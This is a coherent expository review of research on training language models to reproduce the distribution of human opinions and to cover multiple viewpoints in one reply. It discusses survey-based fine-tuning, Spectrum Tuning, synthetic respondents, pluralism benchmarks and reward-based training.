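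Part of that improvement needs no training. Jo also searched for the single sampling temperature that brought the original model's answers closest to people's. This cut the mean distance from 0.22 to 0.17, more than half the reduction from fine-tuning. The original model was overconfident, and flattening its answers fixed much of the error without teaching it anything about American opinion. Choosing the best temperature for each question separately reduced the distance to 0.11, but this requires knowing in advance what share of people chose each answer. Temperature can't change how the model ranks the answers, so it can't correct a model that favours the wrong one.

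Jo split the questions at random, so test questions could come from the same survey as training questions and resemble them closely. SubPOP's separate surveys are a harder test. To see whether training on one subject helps with another, Jo gathered more Pew data, sorted it into eight topics, trained a model on each topic and tested each model on all eight. Results improved for nearly every combination of training and test topics. The largest gains were from COVID-19 or politics to trust in institutions, and from attitudes to technology companies to the culture around technology. Jo attributes these gains to opinions that tend to go together. But a model that had only learned to be less confident would also improve on every topic, so comparing the results with temperature scaling for each topic would help to separate the two explanations.

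### What survey training does to ordinary replies

A student model that matches survey shares on multiple-choice questions may not express the same range of views when it writes a paragraph. Jo asked the original model and one trained on Pew answers eight everyday questions, 100 times each, including their thoughts on the death penalty and universal healthcare. Jo saw no discernible difference between the two models' written answers, although training had spread out the model's multiple-choice answers.

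The share of survey respondents who give each answer is the easiest accurate record of disagreement to obtain, but conversations with a chatbot aren't multiple choice. To change what the student model writes, a developer using persona data probably needs training answers in prose, and then has to make sure that the different views appear in the right proportions.

The Pew training also made the model less certain on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the model got fewer questions right on almost all the topics Jo shows. Both tasks require a letter as the answer, and Jo suggests that learning to spread probability over letters made the model less certain when only one letter was correct.

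Jo also trained a model on short open-ended answers from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers given by 100 people. This is harder than multiple choice because different words, such as "umbrella" and "parasol", should count as one answer. The training therefore used the probability of each piece of a word, given the pieces before it. The total variation distance on test questions fell by only about 0.07, to 0.67. The share of questions for which the model produced none of the human answers fell from about 30% to 20%.

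In conversation, that second model started cutting off about one in three stories before the end and usually stopped its jokes before the punchline. Jo attributes this to the short answers in its training data. Its MMLU score improved, and the jokes it started were more varied than those of the original model, which mostly told one kind. These results come from a model with one billion parameters trained for up to 50 passes through the data, so the effects might be milder with larger models or less intensive training.

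### Training on many kinds of variation

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues trained models on a broader dataset, Spectrum Suite, which combines more than 40 sources into over 90 tasks that have no single right answer. Many tasks use one person's survey answers, ratings of texts or choices between chatbot replies. Others consist of interchangeable texts, some of them synthetic, or random draws, such as numbers from a normal distribution.

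Most training examples start with a description of the task, followed by a series of questions and answers from the same source in random order. The loss counts only the answers. Before the first answer, the model has only the description to go on, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything the description allows. After each answer, it can narrow its guess. The other fifth of the examples leave out the description, and for these the loss also skips the first answer, because the model would have no basis for predicting it.

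The running example shows what a student can learn from the later answers. Suppose again that each group splits on a second question exactly as it does on assisted dying, and that the two answers are unrelated within a group. A well-trained model would start at 69% yes on the second question. It should raise that to 84% if the same person has just said yes to assisted dying, and lower it to 36% if they said no. Training on isolated questions doesn't teach a student to make these adjustments.

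The researchers applied this training to models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. They tested whether the trained models matched known distributions on seven datasets from sources outside the training data, including global opinion surveys, book ratings and answers to contested policy questions. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence across models and datasets. The last column counts the different valid answers in 100 attempts at separate tasks with many right answers, when the model is given only a description.

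| Version of the model | Divergence from the target | Different valid answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning, starting from the pre-trained model | 0.069 | 36.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning, starting from the instruction-tuned model | 0.069 | 33.4 |
| Spectrum Tuning, with the loss on the first answer only | 0.067 | 37.9 |
| The same method on data with single correct answers | 0.111 | 12.7 |

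Using the pre-trained model gives most of the improvement over an instruction-tuned model without further training. Spectrum Tuning did better than the pre-trained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, matched it in 10 and did worse in one. It has a clearer advantage in following the task. Given an instruction and no examples, the tuned models put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with only about half for pre-trained models.

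The fourth row is the most useful for a developer whose assistant has already lost its range of views. Training an instruction-tuned model on data with a real spread reduced its divergence from 0.228 to the same 0.069. Post-training had hidden the spread, but about 39,000 training sequences restored it on unseen datasets. The fifth row shows that models can match a population without training on a series of answers. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on one answer at a time did as well on this measure. The later answers in a series mainly helped the models learn from examples in the prompt.

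The quality of the data mattered more than the method. The version in the last row was trained on only 3,900 sequences of questions with single correct answers, and its divergence was 0.111. Training on the same amount of Spectrum Suite data gave a lower divergence of 0.086, but this was no better than the pre-trained model's.

Spectrum Tuning also brought models' confidence closer to their accuracy when they predicted individual people's answers. When the spectrum-tuned Gemma model used a few of a person's answers in the World Values Survey to predict others, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the pre-trained version and 22 for the instruction-tuned one. Its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 42.6%, compared with 42.1% for the pre-trained version and 40.4% for the instruction-tuned one.

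The resulting models don't work well as assistants, though. They performed about as well as pre-trained models on general tests and worse than instruction-tuned ones. When prompted to chat, the tuned Gemma model often ignored requirements such as answering in five words. Fixing that with ordinary post-training would repeat the step that removed the spread of views. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suggest that following instructions and matching a population's views may conflict so much that developers will need separate models, or a way to combine them when a user asks a question.

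SubPOP, Jo's study and Spectrum Tuning all rely mainly on records of what people actually said. They show that a student model can learn a population's spread of views from good data, but not that a teacher model answering as invented personas would supply such data.

### Synthetic respondents edited to match people

The closest test with synthetic respondents comes from *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces Chiron, which is built from the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, partly to simulate participants in social science experiments. Journals rarely publish each participant's answers, but they publish averages, standard deviations and the size of the differences between conditions.

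Ye and colleagues therefore started with answers that a panel of language models had given to 63 published experiments. They selected as many simulated respondents for each condition as the original study had participants, and then edited their answers. In symbols, they looked for the set of answers Y that solves

minimise D(Y, Q), subject to E(Y) ≤ ε

Here Q is the set of original model answers, D is the share of answers that the editing changes, and E is the remaining difference from the published human statistics. The edited respondents matched those statistics almost exactly, and the student then trained on 23,191 of them. Within a condition, every respondent had the same prompt but a different answer, so this part of the training set was stripped in the sense used for persona data.

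Suppose a teacher writes 950 yes answers and 50 no answers for the running example's 1,000 personas, but a survey shows that 69% of people say yes. To match the survey, the developer would change 260 answers from yes to no. Changing any 260 would produce the right total, but the new answers could go to the wrong personas. This makes no difference for stripped data, but for labelled data the developer would also need survey figures for each group.

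The tests used 15 other experiments, with each model playing 4,277 participants. Ye and colleagues compared the simulated and human effects using Cohen's d, this time for the difference between two experimental conditions. If real participants' average answers differ by half a point between conditions, with a standard deviation of 1 within each, d is 0.5. A model that reproduces that difference but gives nearly identical answers within each condition, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a d of 5.

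| Measure | Chiron | Unmodified Qwen model | Three frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in Cohen's d | 0.224 | 0.798 | 1.254 to 3.895 |
| Error in response distributions | 0.076 | 0.125 to 0.164 (all four baselines) | 0.125 to 0.164 (all four baselines) |
| Correct direction of the effect | 90.5% | 78.6% to 83.3% (all four baselines) | 78.6% to 83.3% (all four baselines) |

The frontier models were GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the lack of spread that earlier studies found in older models persists in some of the strongest systems of 2026. In one study, each of the three produced a pair of conditions with no variation. Ye and colleagues emphasise that Chiron's error in effect size is 82% to 94% lower than that of the frontier models. The fairer comparison is with the model Chiron started from, and Chiron's error is 72% lower than that model's, which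 is still a large improvement.

Chiron did worse on one measure, an F1 score for predicting which of 53 differences would be statistically significant. It scored 0.678, and the other models 0.741 to 0.785. The researchers point out that F1 gives no credit for correctly predicting that a difference is not significant, which Chiron did 14 times and the others two to five times. That is a reasonable defence, but Chiron still isn't the most accurate model when both kinds of correct prediction are counted. It was right 34 times out of 53, and the others somewhere between 31 and 36 times.

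It is unclear how much the synthetic respondents contribute to Chiron's performance, because the model also trained on real people's questionnaires and writing, including more than a million individual answers. All the main evaluations use this jointly trained model. Comparing it with a version trained without the edited respondents and another trained on the unedited ones would show what each part contributes.

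Matching a population's average and standard deviation also doesn't guarantee matching its distribution of views. On a five-point scale, a population split evenly between 2 and 4 has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. So does a population in which three-quarters choose 3 and the rest divide equally between 1 and 5, even though most of its members agree. Where the published statistics can't distinguish these populations, the choice between them depends on the models that wrote the original answers. For questions about contested values, a developer would want the share of people choosing each option, which opinion surveys usually publish.

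### Training on a single ethical voice

The training data in all of these experiments contained a spread of views. Data written from one point of view affect a model's default quite differently. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B to be helpful without any safety training, then trained copies of it to follow different ethical outlooks: judging actions by their consequences, following moral rules, aiming at good character, or deferring to human authority.

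Each outlook had a constitution, a short statement of principles. A larger model, Hermes 3 405B, used it to criticise and rewrite answers to harmful requests, and the student model trained on the rewritten answers. Each student trained on only 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful replies. In some versions, all 500 safety examples came from one category, such as requests for help with harassment.

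The narrow training had effects well beyond its subject. Students trained on safety examples about only harassment or only illegal acts also became safer on categories that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. The students' stated beliefs also changed. Del Pinal and colleagues asked them whether they would say, for example, that one should follow moral rules even when breaking them would do less harm. The student trained on narrow consequentialist examples agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with rule-based ones. Some outlooks carried over to new situations better than others.

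The researchers explain this with the persona selection model, a hypothesis that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters and that later training mostly picks out one of them. If that is right, the student infers what sort of character would give the 500 answers and answers other questions as that character, rather than learning each answer separately.

Answers from a thousand personas share whatever the teacher model adds to all of them, such as its caution or its preferred way of weighing harms. A student model might learn these shared traits more readily than the disagreements between the personas. That would help with steering a model towards one stance, but it would be a problem for anyone who wants a model to express many. Average agreement with ethical statements is also weak evidence of how much a student's views vary, since a student that is consequentialist on average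 could vary a great deal or not at all.

Del Pinal and colleagues trained a separate student for each outlook, so they didn't test the more relevant question of whether a single student can learn a mixture of outlooks. To test this, a developer could pool the answers written under all four constitutions, train one student on them, and ask it the same ethical questions many times without a persona. The student might answer as each of the four characters at different times, or always as whichever character pre-training made most familiar. A student that fully minimized the supervised fine-tuning loss would reproduce the mixture on the training questions, but it might not do so on new ones.

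### Keeping the spread outside one model

A developer can also avoid the problem by spreading the views across several models. Modular Pluralism does this with a pool of smaller community models. To represent a population, it weights each community model by that community's share of the population, and a larger model combines their opinions into a final distribution of views.

Suh and colleagues ran this method as a baseline for SubPOP. It chose a group's most common answer more often than prompting did, cutting the error rate on the Pew questions from 72.7% to 55.6%. But it matched the distribution of people's answers less well than an even spread over the options would. Its Wasserstein distance from that distribution was 0.285 on the Pew questions and 0.279 on the General Social Survey, compared with 0.178 and 0.208 for the even spread. Suh and colleagues attribute this partly to the design,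 which looks for the most likely answer, and partly to the instruction-tuned model that does the combining, since such models put nearly all their probability on one option. They were testing the method as a rival to their own, and a different combining model might do better.

Jo objects that the method assumes each community model represents its community faithfully, which is hard to test. A failure of this assumption would hardly show in the running example, because completely one-sided models for groups A and B, weighted 70:30, come within a point of the true share. But suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 60% of the other support a proposal. If each model always gives its group's majority answer, both will answer yes, and the combined share will be 100% instead of 70%. Combining models preserves disagreement between communities, but it can't restore disagreement within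 a community that the community's model has lost.

Russo and colleagues varied the values in the prompt instead. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, counts how often people mention each of the 60 values when they discuss a given topic, such as family or work. For each reply, it draws a few values at random according to those frequencies, with a weight for each, and tells the model to judge the dilemma by them. This resembles persona prompting, but the persona consists of values taken from real people's explanations.

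Using the value frequencies worked much better than describing the person. The average error fell from 0.22, for a panel that pooled the ten models, to 0.08. On the most divided dilemmas it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. The ten most common values made up 51.3% of the models' mentions, down from 81.6%. Replacing the 60 values with the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, a standard framework in psychology, gave no improvement. Part of the gain may come from overlap between the data used to calculate the value frequencies and the data used to test them, although frequencies for a whole topic are a weak guide to the verdict on any one dilemma.

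The contrast with age and gender personas fits Suchecki and Florès's finding that models' survey answers depended heavily on whichever stated value was closest to the question. This dependence makes it hard to simulate a particular person, but it lets a developer strongly influence which side a reply takes. Sampled values look like a better starting point than sampled demographics for creating persona data that contain real disagreement about moral questions. Russo and colleagues only prompted models this way and didn't train a student model on the results.

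They also note that their test asks about the same dilemma dozens of times, while a person seeking advice usually gets a single reply, and they suggest including several moral perspectives in that reply.

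## Whether trained models cover the range of views in one answer

A model that gives every user nearly the same reply may still express many views. For example, a single reply can explain why some people support assisted dying and why others oppose it. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that when a pre-trained model becomes an assistant, the variety once spread across several short answers largely moves into one longer answer.

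### From many short answers to one long one

Lake and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B and its chat version 434 short questions on disputed topics, and sampled five replies to each question from both models. They measured the overlap between two replies to the same question as the fraction of words in either reply that appeared in both. Overlap rose from 0.17 in the pre-trained model to 0.36 in the chat model, and the average reply became eleven times as long. GPT-4 sorted the replies into yes, no, both and other. The pre-trained model mostly took one side, while the chat model presented both sides much more often and changed its stance less from one reply to the next.

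This result is compatible with the finding that post-trained models match people's answers to opinion surveys less well than pre-trained ones. A multiple-choice question requires a model to pick one option, so a model that has learned to explain both sides can't show that ability in its answer.

The researchers also checked whether post-training had removed anything useful. For a second set of 50 open-ended questions, they compared each chat reply with five replies from the pre-trained model. GPT-4 rated how much of each pre-trained reply's content the chat reply covered, and how helpful the pre-trained reply was. Pre-trained replies that included something the chat reply left out were usually unhelpful.

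The evidence for that claim is weaker for opinions than for information. GPT-4 is itself an assistant and may rate an opinion as unhelpful because it is one-sided. Five replies are also too few to capture rare views reliably. If one reply in ten from the pre-trained model expresses a view, 59% of sets of five won't contain it, and the low sampling temperature of 0.5 makes rare views even rarer. Some of the disputed questions have little to do with values, such as one about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, and that their method can't detect views the pre-trained model lacks.

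They also tried to reproduce the chat model's behaviour by prompting the pre-trained model, with no further training. When the prompt contained example answers and a short summary of the chat model's reply, the pre-trained model's closest attempt overlapped with that reply by 0.33 on the open-ended questions, about as much as two replies from the chat model overlapped with each other (0.34). The summary gives away much of the content, so this doesn't prove that the pre-trained model would have found the same views by itself. But it suggests that the ability to set out several views in one reply comes from pre-training, and that post-training mainly makes this the default.

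### What persona data would teach

Training on ordinary persona data would push a student model away from covering the range of views in one answer. Each persona-conditioned answer argues for one person's view, so a student that reproduced the data perfectly would never present both sides in one reply, even if it did so before training.

To preserve a model's habit of covering several views in one answer, the developer could merge the persona answers before training. A language model would group the 1,000 answers by position and write one reply that gives the reasons for each. A student model that learned to write such replies would present the personas' views together but keep them distinct.

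Merging turns all 1,000 answers into a single training example, so it makes more sense to ask many questions and use a few personas for each. But too few personas can miss minority views. Twenty randomly chosen personas would almost always include both a yes and a no but would have a 36% chance of missing a view held by 5% of personas. Including that view with 90% probability takes about 45 personas. Even then, the merging model might drop it as an outlier or to save space.

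Even a complete list of views doesn't show how common each one is, and the space given to each side can mislead. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) examined the explanations models wrote for difficult clinical decisions. On a scale where 1 means a reply mentions all the values on both sides, the models averaged 0.86. They averaged only 0.61 on a second score, which measured how evenly replies divided their emphasis. Their final recommendations were also highly consistent, so a patient would read about both options but get the same advice nearly every time.

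Listing a view is also easier than arguing for it. A student model could write that "others believe killing is always wrong" in every reply and still be unable to argue for that view in a way its supporters would recognise. To check for this, the developer would have to test steerable pluralism by asking the model for each position separately and showing the results to people who hold it.

### Asking people whether a reply represents them

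*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* measures whether people recognise their view in a model's reply by asking them. Its benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 15 on politics and 45 on everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant answered three questions in their own words, rated how well replies from eight models represented their perspective, and voted on at least ten statements that other participants had written.

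To identify people who share a view, an algorithm groups participants who voted similarly on the same statements, so the researchers don't need a language model to decide whether two differently worded opinions mean the same thing. The groups seem meaningful, since participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group that they voted on, compared with 49% of those from other groups.

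A reply covers a group's view if the group's members rate it at least 4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. The score for a question is the share of groups covered, either counting all groups equally or weighting them by size. On gun control, for example, participants formed six groups. A reply that covered the largest group (about 61% of participants) and one other (about 5%) would have an unweighted score of 2/6 = 0.33 and a weighted score of 0.66.

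The table gives the average scores, with the models' figures adjusted for the difficulty of the questions:

| | All views count equally | Views count by size |
|---|---|---|
| Covering only the largest group on every question | 0.169 | 0.524 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3, the best model | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covers it | 0.687 | 0.768 |

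All eight models covered more than one view per question on average, but seven had a lower weighted score than a reply that satisfied only the largest group would, so those seven often failed to satisfy that group. This may be because people in a large group agree less about whether a reply represents them, which makes an average rating of 4 harder to reach.

The unweighted score has the opposite problem, because it gives very small groups the same weight as large ones. About 60 people answered each question, and the political questions produced 9.6 groups on average. On the question about diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.25 for satisfying one group out of four, and that group contained 1.7% of the participants, or about one person. The average score therefore falls 0.6 short of full coverage partly because models fail to satisfy individuals, which may not matter much to a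 developer.

The views also come from Americans. Wu and Bodhwani suggest varying the set of views by population, so that readers of a score would know whose range of opinion a reply covers.

A developer can't recruit 1,208 people after every training run, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings of replies to the political questions. The prompt included the participant's written opinion and some of their ratings of other replies. The predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 from using the participant's average rating of the other seven replies. Gemini did better at ranking models, with a correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking, but it overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coverage by nearly half (0.329 against 0.226). Among newer models, all from 2025, it scored Grok-4 at 0.348, GPT-5.1 at 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro at 0.188,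 the lowest of the eleven models. No people rated those three.

Seven of the paper's models also appeared in an earlier study of political slant, and the ones that people judged more neutral tended to cover fewer views (correlation −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a link, but the proposed explanation is plausible. A single centrist reply can look neutral to both parties while leaving out what many of their supporters think. Training a student to sound neutral could therefore produce blending.

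*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* uses another method, PluralEval, which splits crowd responses from existing discussions into claims that don't overlap and checks how many of them a model's reply covers. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), a language model judges which claims are covered, so the people who hold the views don't rate the reply. This makes the method cheaper to apply to new topics, but it measures whether a view appears, which is a lower standard than whether its holders feel represented.

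PluralEval found that models covered fewer views when the prompt indicated what the user believed. Labelled persona data might make this worse, because it trains a student model to fit its answer to the person described in the prompt, and a user who mentions a belief has given part of such a description. Developers who train on this data should test coverage both with and without a hint about the user.

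### Training a model to cover more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used a method called OP-GRPO to train small models to set out many perspectives without being asked. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* is the most direct test of whether synthetic perspectives can teach Overton pluralism.

The perspectives came from ValuePrism, a dataset in which a language model listed the values, rights and duties at stake in everyday situations and people reviewed the results. For stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed, the perspectives include justice, the rule of law and the duty not to steal, each with a sentence of explanation. These are considerations rather than the opinions of particular personas.

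Fu and colleagues found at least one redundant perspective in 16,123 of 31,028 situations. They removed the repeats and used a language model to write new perspectives where fewer than five remained. People reviewed and lightly edited the additions. The share of situations without redundancy rose from 48.0% to 90.8%.

In the first of two training stages, Qwen3-14B wrote 16,000 answers, each with a list of perspectives followed by a prose summary. The student models learned to reproduce these answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This stage closely resembles training on merged persona answers, except that the perspectives represent values instead of people. The results compare prompted models only with fully trained ones, so they don't show how much training on the merged answers achieved by itself.

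The second stage used GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that scores a batch of sampled replies to each prompt against one another. Each reply earned rewards for three things:

- **Coverage:** the share of the reference perspectives that the reply's own list matched.
- **Uniqueness:** the share of the listed perspectives that were distinct from one another.
- **Format:** a small reward for keeping to the required layout.

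Suppose a situation has five reference perspectives, and a student lists six, of which three match references and two repeat each other. Coverage is 3/5 and uniqueness is 5/6. The researchers scored these shares in steps, so the reply earns 1.2 out of 1.5 points for coverage and 0.2 out of 0.3 for uniqueness.

Fu and colleagues used a small model to score the similarity between every listed perspective and every reference. Simple matching could link several perspectives to the same reference, so they accepted a pair only if the two were each other's best match and their similarity was at least 0.70. They then removed both before looking for the next pair. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 54.6 on five-perspective situations when trained with this rule and 39.4 without it.

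Without the uniqueness reward, replies kept getting longer during training, because a student could raise its coverage by adding sentences. But giving uniqueness the same weight as coverage cut the score from 54.6 to 43.7.

The researchers tested the student models on 2,000 situations from the same dataset. Another model estimated the probability that a reply implied a given reference perspective. The score is the average probability times 100, not the percentage of views covered. The researchers also ran OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

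| Model | Same dataset, plain prompt | Same dataset, prompt asking for several perspectives | Same dataset, after training | OvertonBench, prompt asking for several perspectives | OvertonBench, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.4 | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.0 | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |

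On situations from the same dataset, all four small students did better than GPT-5.4 did when asked for several perspectives (39.2). They didn't do this by writing more. Summaries from the trained Qwen2.5-3B averaged 327 tokens, while those from one of the larger prompted models averaged 897.

### How much the synthetic perspectives taught

Compared with asking for several perspectives, training raised the score by 72% to 115% on the dataset's own situations but by only 8% to 27% on OvertonBench. GPT-5.4 also moved ahead of all four student models on OvertonBench, scoring 0.441.

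The students probably learned both to cover more views in general and which kinds of perspective the dataset contains. Their training references were values, rights and duties, but the prompt given to the untrained models asked for historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, which is a poor way to elicit a list that includes the right to property. Asking the untrained models for values, rights and duties would have been a fairer comparison.

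The OvertonBench gains are better evidence, because the opinions came from people and the questions came from other sources. But Fu and colleagues changed the judge's instructions. The original judge predicts how well a person would feel represented by the whole reply, while the new one checks whether at least one clear perspective in the reply matches the person's view. They argue that the original standard often favours a reply that takes one side over a reply that sets out several. That is a reasonable concern about measuring Overton pluralism, but the change also makes the test closer to what the students were trained to do. The students' scores can't be compared with the human scores for other models, and no participants have rated the students' replies.

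The reward also has no term for validity. It penalises a student for repeating itself but not for adding a perspective that matches no reference. In a sample reply about stealing from a corrupt government, the trained model listed 13 perspectives for a situation with 10 references, so at least three matched nothing. People may still hold those views, but the reward doesn't measure whether they do.

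OP-GRPO shows that a developer can train a small model to list more considerations by using machine-generated ones and rewarding coverage directly. It offers little evidence that varied data will make a model pluralistic without such a reward. The researchers didn't use personas, and listing considerations differs from listing positions, since two people who care about both autonomy and the protection of life can still disagree about assisted dying if they weigh the two differently.

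A persona version would replace the reference perspectives with several personas' positions and the reasons for each, so the reward would be only as good as the teacher's personas. If the teacher gave every religious persona the same stereotyped argument, the student would be rewarded for repeating it. Before training, a developer could compare the references with OvertonBench's written opinions to see whether real people's positions were missing.

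Modular Pluralism skips this training and instead merges several models' answers to each question. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, it used a 14-billion-parameter model as the summariser and scored 39.2 on the dataset's own situations, well below the trained students. On OvertonBench it scored 0.389, ahead of the two smaller Qwen students and behind the other two. When Fu and colleagues repeated the first test with a different model estimating the probabilities, the trained Qwen2.5-3B scored 25.8 and Modular Pluralism 26.0 on situations with ten references. The advantage of training over merging therefore depends partly on which model does the scoring.
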